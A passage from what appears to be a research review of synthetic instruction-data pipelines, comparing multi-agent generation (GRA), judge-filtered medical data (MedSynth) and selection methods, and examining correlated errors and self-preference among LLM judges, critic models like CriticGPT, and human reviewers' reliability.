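GRA's data beat the seed data in all six cases, by an average of 12.7 points for Qwen and 6.4 for Llama. GRA's data was 8.83 points ahead of data from the 72-billion-parameter model with Qwen as the student, and 0.59 behind with Llama. The claim that GRA's data matches the larger model's therefore holds for both students, but GRA has a large advantage only with Qwen.

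The GRA figures also come from the best of five rounds. Gao and colleagues trained a student after each round on all the data so far, and reported the round with the highest average. With Llama and the Condor seeds, the scores were 47.21, 50.31, 49.57, 50.75 and 51.60, so the best round was also the last. But picking the best round can only help GRA, so its deficit with Llama may be slightly larger than reported.

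The advantage with Qwen comes from half of the benchmarks. The next table averages the Qwen student's scores over the three seed datasets.

| Benchmark | GRA | Data from Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 62.0 | 36.0 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 76.5 | 55.5 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 64.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.4 | 18.2 |
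| School maths (GSM8K) | 64.7 | 60.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 41.5 | 55.5 |

GPQA questions have four options, so a student that guessed would score about 25%. After training on the large model's data, the student averaged 18.2%, and it scored 14.1% with the Condor seeds. These scores are too far below chance to be explained by ignorance alone. More likely, the student often answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, which would also lower its scores on the other multiple-choice tests. If so, much of the 8.83 points comes from the style of the large model's answers rather than mistakes in them. On competition maths, the large model's data were better by 14 points with Qwen and 6 with Llama.

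Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the students to Qwen's greater ability as a base model. That could explain why Qwen did better than Llama on GRA's data, but not why the two students scored almost the same on the 72-billion-parameter model's data (52.4 and 52.1). A mismatch between teacher and student doesn't explain the difference either. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) recommends choosing a teacher from the student's own model family, but here a Qwen teacher was a poor match for a Qwen student.

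### Did both sides use the same computation?

Gao and colleagues say GRA requires "orders-of-magnitude fewer computational resources" than the large model. They give no token counts, GPU hours or costs to support this, and they don't describe how they produced the large model's data.

A rough count makes the claim doubtful. Processing a token takes about nine times as much arithmetic in a 72-billion-parameter model as in an 8-billion-parameter one. But each GRA example needs about ten calls to a small model: three to write the keywords, instruction and response, three to review the instruction, three to review the response, and one to write the summary. If the calls were equally long, the ten together would take about as much arithmetic as one call to the large model. Rejected candidates and adjudication would add to GRA's total, but the review calls mostly read text, which is faster than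 writing it, so GRA may still use somewhat less computing time. Its clearer advantage is memory, since each small model fits on one ordinary data-centre GPU.

The saving disappears if the models are too small. When Gao and colleagues tried models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, only about 0.1% of the candidates were valid, so a round of 10,000 valid examples would take about 10 million attempts.

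A fair comparison would give both sides the same compute budget. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) did this for maths problems, with Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B as generators. Based on parameter count, the smaller model can write about three answers with the compute the larger one uses for one. Students trained on the smaller model's answers did better, including a student larger than the model that taught it. This supports the use of small generators, but it did not involve a committee. The quality of GRA's data might therefore come from generating examples with less compute per example, and the missing control is one small model that uses GRA's whole compute budget to write more examples.

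*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that unequal budgets are a common problem in research on multi-agent systems. *PACE* (2026) pooled published comparisons on question-answering tasks. Multi-agent systems outperformed repeated sampling from a single model in only 24% of 360 comparisons. In 114 comparisons that controlled the number of reasoning tokens or iterations, they had no advantage on average. Writing training data is a different task, so these results are a reason to require budget controls, but we can't use them to predict the outcome.

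### What the Reviewers added

Gao and colleagues tested the review stage with Alpaca seeds and the Llama student. The student scored about 51 both without review and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the only Reviewer, and the two scores differed by less than 0.2 points. It scored 52.14 with full GRA and 51.31 when a majority vote replaced the Adjudicator.

The same student had scored 45.88 with the original Alpaca data. Unreviewed examples from the small models thus produced more than four-fifths of GRA's gain. The whole review system added about one point, which is small compared with the variation elsewhere in the paper. When Gao and colleagues tried nine combinations of the two thresholds with the Qwen student, the average ranged from 57.92 to 61.22 with no clear pattern, and school maths scores ranged from 46 to 73. Raising the minimum mean score from 7.5 to 8.5 did not improve the data.

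The researchers offer two explanations for the single Reviewer's failure. Small models may be poor judges of quality, or the unreviewed data may already have been good enough. The maths example favours the first, since two of the three Reviewers approved a wrong sum, but it is only one case, and they picked it to illustrate the Adjudicator's role.

Qwen2.5-72B also scored the accepted examples and gave 87.3% of them more than 8. This only weakly supports the second explanation, because the larger model may have learned some of the same false claims as the small ones, and scores for accepted examples can't show whether the Reviewers were right to reject the others.

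People could tell which explanation is right by checking several hundred unreviewed examples against reliable sources, then comparing their verdicts with the Reviewer's. If they found faults in only 2% of the examples, there was little for any Reviewer to catch. If they found faults in 30% and the Reviewer had passed most of the faulty examples, the Reviewer was failing to detect faults.

The check might also show that the Reviewer caught many faults but the benchmarks didn't reflect the improvement. Guha and colleagues' experiments with filters make this third explanation plausible. To test it, researchers could train one student on data cleaned by people and another on the same number of uncleaned examples. If the two students' scores matched, even a perfect Reviewer could not have raised them.

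Another experiment suggests that having several Generators mattered more than having several reviewers. With Alpaca seeds, the Qwen student scored 52.07 when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct filled every role, 48.59 when five models had fixed roles, and 59.52 when five models had random roles. Gao and colleagues take this as proof of the value of collaboration. But the models in fixed roles also reviewed each other's work, and the student scored lower with them than with the single model. If one model wrote all the examples in the fixed arrangement, as fixed roles imply, random roles mainly added a mixture of writers. A test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every role would help, because Llama may have been a poor choice of single model.

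New instructions were not essential either. When the small models kept Alpaca's instructions, rewrote only the responses and reviewed them as usual, the Qwen student scored 59.97, slightly above the 59.52 it scored when trained on GRA's new examples. Much of CoEvol's improvement also came from replacing Alpaca's old responses. But rewriting the Condor data in the same way lowered the Qwen student's score from 50.61 to 45.50.

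### MedSynth without its judge

A medical dataset provides another test of what a judge contributes. Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025), in *MedSynth*, generated more than 10,000 pairs of clinical notes and doctor-patient conversations, covering about 2,000 conditions. GPT-4o played every role. One agent writes a scenario with 13 variables, such as symptoms, medical history and test results. A Scenario Judge then makes three checks:

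1. At least four of the 13 variables differ from those in each scenario already approved for the condition.
2. The symptoms, tests, diagnosis and treatment are medically correct.
3. The scenario could plausibly happen.

If a scenario fails, the judge explains why and the first agent tries again. Other agents turn approved scenarios into notes and the notes into conversations. The judge receives only the scenario, so it can't catch a wrong dose that a later agent introduces.

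For the ablation, Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues generated three sets of 246 examples, one with GPT-4o as the judge, one with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and one with no judge. They added 67 human-made examples to each set and trained a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. Three language models then voted on which trained model had done better on each test item. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 40 items.

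| Comparison | Writing notes from conversations | Writing conversations from notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge against no judge | GPT-4o judge, 57.5% | No judge, 55% |
| Llama judge against no judge | No judge, 52.5% | Llama judge, 55% |

The results reverse from one task to the other, and none is far from an even split. Forty fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 57.5% to 42.5% about 43% of the time. Scores for word overlap with reference texts were slightly higher with no judge for notes and with the GPT-4o judge for conversations, the opposite of the vote in both tasks.

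So the ablation can't show whether the judge helped. It also measures only training value, so a judge could have removed every dangerous treatment plan from the 246 scenarios without changing which student wrote better notes. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues warn that their pipeline does not guarantee medical correctness and advise against using the dataset as a source of medical information. Generating the dataset cost about $0.45 per pair, and paying a doctor to review each pair for even a few minutes would have cost many times more.

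### Choosing examples by many models' answers

GRA and MedSynth use models to judge examples. *CROWDSELECT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at how well different models handled the same instruction. It uses an existing collection of 100,000 instructions with answers from 19 models. Reward models, which are trained to score answers, had already rated every answer, and CrowdSelect calculates three signals from these ratings.

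- **Difficulty** is the average rating with a minus sign, so it is high when most models did badly.
- **Separability** is the variance of the ratings, which is high when some models did well and others badly.
- **Stability** measures how closely the ratings follow model size within each family. It is high when larger models consistently did better.

Suppose three models answer a timetable question and their responses are rated 9, 9 and 3. The average is 7 and the variance is 8. CrowdSelect treats the question as valuable because the responses differ in quality. If all three were rated 9, the variance would be zero, and CrowdSelect would treat the question as less useful because it doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. In GRA, several Reviewers rate the same response, so a wide spread means that they disagree about it, which makes the response suspect.

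CrowdSelect puts the signals on a common scale and adds them, giving stability double weight. It groups the instructions into ten clusters by meaning and takes the same number of high-scoring ones from each. The final dataset has 1,000 instructions, each with its highest-rated answer.

The results depended on the student model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench before the extra training, 6.36 after training on 1,000 random examples and 7.10 after training on the examples CrowdSelect selected. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 7.14 before the extra training, 6.79 with random examples and 7.13 with CrowdSelect. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the student's answers with another model's, CrowdSelect improved both students' scores. Li and colleagues averaged three runs of each experiment.

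They also compared answers from all 19 models with answers from one large model. Across four students and the three separate signals, the many-model version scored higher on Arena-Hard in 11 of 12 comparisons with Llama-3.1-405B and in all 12 with Qwen2.5-72B. The average leads were 3.3 and 4.2 points. This lead is more consistent than GRA's lead over a large generator. As with Star-Agents, though, the gain may come from picking the best of many answers (here 19) rather than from using many models.

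None of the three signals measures whether an answer is true. CrowdSelect can choose a false answer if the reward models score it highly. The difficulty signal could even favour defective examples, because an instruction whose timetable is missing may get poor answers from every model and so appear hard. The stability signal might offset this, since a larger model has no better chance of guessing the missing times. However, nobody counted the defective instructions among the 1,000.

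The method also takes a lot of computation unless the answers already exist. Nineteen models answering 100,000 instructions produce 1.9 million answers, or 1,900 for every example that CrowdSelect keeps. Li and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and the risk that the reward models' biases carry over into the selection.

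## Whether nine judges amount to nine opinions

GRA treats agreement among its Reviewers as a sign that a response is sound, which is reasonable only if the Reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a dataset, independently of one another. All three would then miss only 2.7% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and nine such reviewers would all miss about one in 50,000.

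Now suppose that 15 of every 100 errors rest on a misconception that all the reviewers share, such as the false rule about healthcare in Australia. Each reviewer misses those 15 and a random 15 of the other 85. That is still 30%, so testing any single reviewer would give the same result as before. But 15.5% of the errors are now missed by all three reviewers, nearly six times as many as before, and adding six more reviewers would lower this only to 15.0%.

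The two cases differ in the correlation between reviewers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if two reviewers always miss the same errors. In the second case it is 0.41, and real language models can come close to that.

### Nine judges and 3,000 questions

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

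Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is their average correlation. This panel has 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would have only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Five of the nine judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average.

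The table adds RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, on which Kohli ran the same panel.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy (%) | Best single judge (%) | Simulated independent panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
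| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two questions out of 1,000. In the simulation, each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others. For the three language datasets, Kohli set those rates separately for easy, medium and hard items, since judges could fail together simply because some items are hard. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so shared errors on items that are easy for people and hard for models would still count as unexplained correlation. The distinction matters little to a developer, since the panel misses those items either way.

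All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Agreement is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it looks. If judges of this quality made errors independently, they would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items instead of 9.1%.

Other ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. One method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and another gives more weight to judges that did well on items with known answers. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. On MNLI, dropping a judge often worked better than reweighting, and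 when Kohli left out one judge at a time, the panel improved in six of the nine cases.

Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature left the number of effective votes on MNLI almost unchanged. Having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and also reduced accuracy. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets, so people also share errors, but apparently fewer than the judges do.

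### Models from different developers

Choosing judges from different companies did little to avoid shared errors on MNLI, where Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.39 between judges from different families and 0.44 between judges from the same family. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on a much larger scale. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrong, using 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company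 agreed on more wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models, even those with different developers and designs.

Better models may not solve the problem. A stronger generator and a stronger judge will each make fewer mistakes, but the judge may be more likely to share the mistakes the generator still makes. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. That model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

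Using models from different families does reduce correlation a little, but this may not reduce the number of errors that get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two reviewers both accept:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that the two reviewers accept, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing the share each reviewer accepts to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

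Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair of reviewers is safer than relying on which families they come from.

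Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no answer key. A developer gives both reviewers a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both reviewers accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one. When they applied it to the models' own yes-or-no answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, it revealed 30 to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

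### Errors that every model makes

The number of effective votes depends on the average correlation between pairs of judges, which doesn't determine how often the whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but different rates of failing all at once. No method of choosing among a group's answers can achieve an accuracy above 100% minus the rate at which all its models fail together.

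Chen gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers. Every model attempted 330 of the problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%). An estimate based on pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. Some of the 17 shared failures could be due to faults in the answer key or the marking program, which would make every model appear to fail.

The format of the question also mattered. There were almost no multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, every model failed the same ten. Most instruction data contain written answers, so the written format is closer to what a reviewer of such data has to judge.

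Voting often did worse than the best model on its own. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models, and a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on the harder of two test sets. Using different models helped when they were about equally good. Three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, although the lead on a set of maths problems was only 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

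### Does this apply to checking training data?

Kohli accepts that panels beat the average judge. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% and the panel scored 72.0%, so a developer who doesn't know which judge is best gains something from a panel. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so finding the right one takes examples with known answers from the same kind of data. On SNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, a difference that a few hundred such examples would probably reveal.

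Judges may also agree on a "wrong" answer because Kohli's questions are often ambiguous and many people would give the same answer. In Kohli's tests, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, and even fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. Ambiguity therefore can't be the main cause of their agreement.

A stronger objection is that none of these tasks involves looking for faults in generated training examples. Errors may overlap less when the work is longer and there are more ways to go wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three recent models checked whether agents' work met a list of requirements, and their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. If overlap there means the errors two judges share divided by all the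 errors either makes, the comparable figure for a typical pair of Kohli's judges would be about 42%. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on the coding tasks, treating optional conditions as requirements, so a lenient judge would have made different mistakes.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

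There is less evidence from generated data itself. The developers of MeditronFO compared judges with a clinician. *PADMÉ* (2026) used judges to filter generated pairs of agent runs, in which one run was labeled as better, and had three people check the labels. Of 36 pairs that the first judge rejected, the human majority agreed with the label on only 14. So the judge was usually right to reject a pair, though it also discarded some good ones. This result concerns one judge, so it can't show how independent a second would be. Nobody seems to have calculated effective votes for a panel that checks instruction-response pairs.

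### Giving the judges sources

Judges that rely only on memory are likely to share misconceptions, because much of their training data is the same. Giving them a source to read should help. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this with three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Zhou and Lin took true claims based on Wikipedia and made false versions by changing a number or a name. The main comparison used false claims that GPT-4o could recognise, so none was impossibly obscure.

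Without sources, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims that contained a wrong number, about three times the share expected if their errors were independent. When the same judges also received a trusted passage on the subject, they did not unanimously accept any false claims.

In another part of the experiment, Zhou and Lin checked claims against sources only when the judges disagreed, much as GRA calls its Adjudicator. This let through 20.1% of the claims with a wrong number, because it never checked the ones that all three judges had accepted. Checking every claim that the majority accepted let none of them through.

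These passages directly contradicted the false claims, so the task was unusually easy. Zhou and Lin also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims, using evidence that nobody had written to match them. The three judges unanimously accepted ten claims without the evidence and none with it, although their individual errors remained somewhat correlated. A panel of larger models did worse without evidence, unanimously accepting 21.

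A developer with a large dataset would have to find the sources automatically. When Zhou and Lin used a simple keyword search to find sources for the scientific claims, judges accepted fewer false claims (about 2%, down from 21.1%) but also fewer true ones (about 30%, down from 59.5%). A pipeline that deleted everything the judges rejected would lose most of its good examples. Sources also don't help with every kind of error. On claims that contradicted themselves, the same judges accepted 13.8% of the false ones with sources and 1.3% without.

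Once the judges have the evidence, a critic from another model family may add little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave every system the same evidence for 300 claims. A single 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186. Asking it five times and taking a vote raised this to 196. In another procedure, two agents proposed quotations for and against each claim, and an auditor assessed them. Using the procedure's verdict when it reached one, and the judge's otherwise, gave 195 correct answers. An auditor from another model family did not make the procedure's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the judge's.

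Experiments therefore provide good support for giving judges sources, at least for short factual claims. No judge in these experiments had a calculator or could run code, so the results don't show whether such tools would make judges' errors less alike.

### A judge's preference for its own family

Judges can also favour a response because of who wrote it. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own responses high scores may be right that they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with a separate set of reference judgments.

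Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a different correction. Judges from four open families compared responses from all four, and no model judged its own. Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, which skewed the naive measure of bias. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's responses over the rest by 16 points, and the Yi judge showed no bias towards Yi. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support that the same family's responses received from different judges. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

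Familiar wording may explain much of this. A judge gave tokens in its own family's responses about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' responses, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The order of the responses was a bigger problem than the family that wrote them. Swapping the order changed the judge's choice in 55.4% of comparisons, more often than choosing at random would have.

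The size of the bias varies with the models and the task. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story requirements. Models, including the judge itself, had picked the sets from a shared list, so the writing style could not reveal who had picked them. The judges' preference for their own sets disappeared when they weren't told whose set they were rating, and returned when the researchers labelled a set as the judge's own, even if the label was false. Removing authors' names is therefore a sensible precaution, although it leaves the writing style intact.

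The bias can also reach a student model through its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another. Their bias score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

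With Mistral-7B as the student, the score averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so using the same model as teacher and judge doesn't always produce a bias. Smaller students showed more bias, perhaps because they mainly learn their teacher's surface style.

A dataset can therefore seem more useful for training than it is if the model that generated it, or a closely related model, grades the student. CoEvol is a possible case, because ChatGPT rewrote the responses and GPT-4 graded the students. Tests that a program marks against fixed answers, such as most of those in OpenThoughts, avoid this bias.

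## People and critic models reviewing training data

Models on a panel can all share a misconception, so developers may want people to review the data as well. But people are slow, and they also miss errors. Earlier researchers had trained models to write critiques that help human reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on real data from ChatGPT's training. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-class model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's answers to programming requests.

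Most of the answers came from OpenAI's pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train models. If a rater misses an error, the model learns from a wrong answer, as it would in SFT.

### How CriticGPT learned to find errors

A critique of an ordinary answer is hard to rate because the rater may not know what the critique missed. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it while reviewing the code. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead creates several references to one list, so changing one changes them all. OpenAI also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

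Each contractor then compared three critiques from models with their own description of the bug. They scored every critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any other serious problem?
- Did it include a trivial complaint?
- Did it include an invented problem?
- How good was it overall?

A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to check against.

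A critic that makes more complaints finds more real bugs but also invents more. To control this, the researchers had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique flags, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favour long critiques. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and flags two passages, and a longer one has a score of 1.2 and flags five. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.7, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the long one wins by 3.7 to 3.0. The researchers did not know which value of $\lambda$ would produce the best training data.

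### Person, model and team

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code and look things up. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, and preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs.

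The natural set contained only errors that a person had already found, so they were easier for people to spot. CriticGPT had an advantage on the inserted bugs because it had trained on similar ones.

In the team condition, the contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
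| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added their own, so they mainly removed false alarms. Raters preferred critiques written by a contractor and CriticGPT together to those written by a person alone in 60% of cases. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the lone person's about as often.

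McAleese and colleagues also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors this way. When second raters checked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to 6%.

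The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates CriticGPT's advantage. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless answers in general. Some contractors may also have accepted critiques too readily. If the contractors were right, deleting every flagged answer would remove about three acceptable answers for each seriously flawed one.

CriticGPT's developers had less success with contest problems. They gave contractors 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions had passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early critic did not help significantly. Because of the cost, the developers didn't train a model on the improved ratings. Their results are good evidence that a critic helps people find errors, but don't show how much the corrections would improve a model trained on them.

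OpenAI has since begun using a model to review every proposed change to its internal code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk by one of CriticGPT's developers. Over 80% of developers' reactions are positive, but these reactions don't show how many bugs the model missed. The model does much better when it can see the whole codebase rather than only the change. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on it too much.

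### Why reviewers miss errors

Even two rounds of human checking can leave many errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) introduced DataRubrics, a scheme for describing dataset quality. To test it, experts labelled 100 papers about datasets, including whether people or models had annotated the data. A second expert then reviewed the labels and corrected mistakes. When the researchers rechecked 100 labels using output from GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong. Many of the wrong labels listed human annotation as a model's work. These labels describe research papers, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for instruction data.

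Reviewers probably miss some errors partly because the text is fluent. A clumsy sentence makes a reader suspicious, but the wrong answer "The journey takes 35 minutes" reads as well as the correct one, so the reviewer has to do the subtraction to catch it. Winata and colleagues found that annotators often overlooked fine details. None of these studies compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same error, so the evidence that fluency hides errors is indirect.

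Fatigue is also plausible, but the evidence is more about effort. McAleese and colleagues thought contractors did worse than the critics mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, but did not measure whether contractors got worse as they worked. Over longer periods, practice may outweigh fatigue. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, and their average accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in the last.

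Lack of expertise is easier to measure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the majority answer from online participants was right 44.3% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5-mini. McAleese and colleagues' contractors were experienced programmers, but some didn't know the Python libraries in the code they reviewed. Specialised data may need specialised reviewers, such as the clinicians who audited MeditronFO's medical examples.

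Reviewers also defer to a machine's suggestions, and the evidence is strongest for this problem. Jain and colleagues gave raters different amounts of help with 280 sentences about which a fact-checking model was unsure. Without help, raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the model had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. Raters who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged.

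Showing raters only search results and quotations worked better. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% where the model was right and did not fall where it was wrong. But this benefit disappeared in the last wave, when the raters had more practice, and showing them the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate overall.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. People did not become significantly better at the questions the model got wrong, where human reviewers are most needed.

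### Training a model on experts' revisions

A model trained on reviewers' edits can extend their work to more examples. Liu and colleagues at Huawei trained a 6-billion-parameter model, CoachLM, on their experts' 2,301 revisions of Alpaca examples. Each prompt contained the original example and a request to improve it, and the response was the expert's version. CoachLM then revised nearly all of Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

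The share of examples that ChatGPT rated as high quality rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. The average response also grew from about 44 words to 143, which may account for some of the rise. When Huawei used CoachLM to help clean 40,000 real instruction pairs, efficiency improved by up to 20%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the ratings.

CoachLM probably learned little about fixing facts, because few of the experts' revisions were mainly factual corrections. Liu and colleagues also kept only the 30% of revisions that changed the most characters, reasoning that CoachLM would learn the most from these. Changing "35 minutes" to "25 minutes" alters one character, so a revision with no other changes would rank near the bottom and be excluded.

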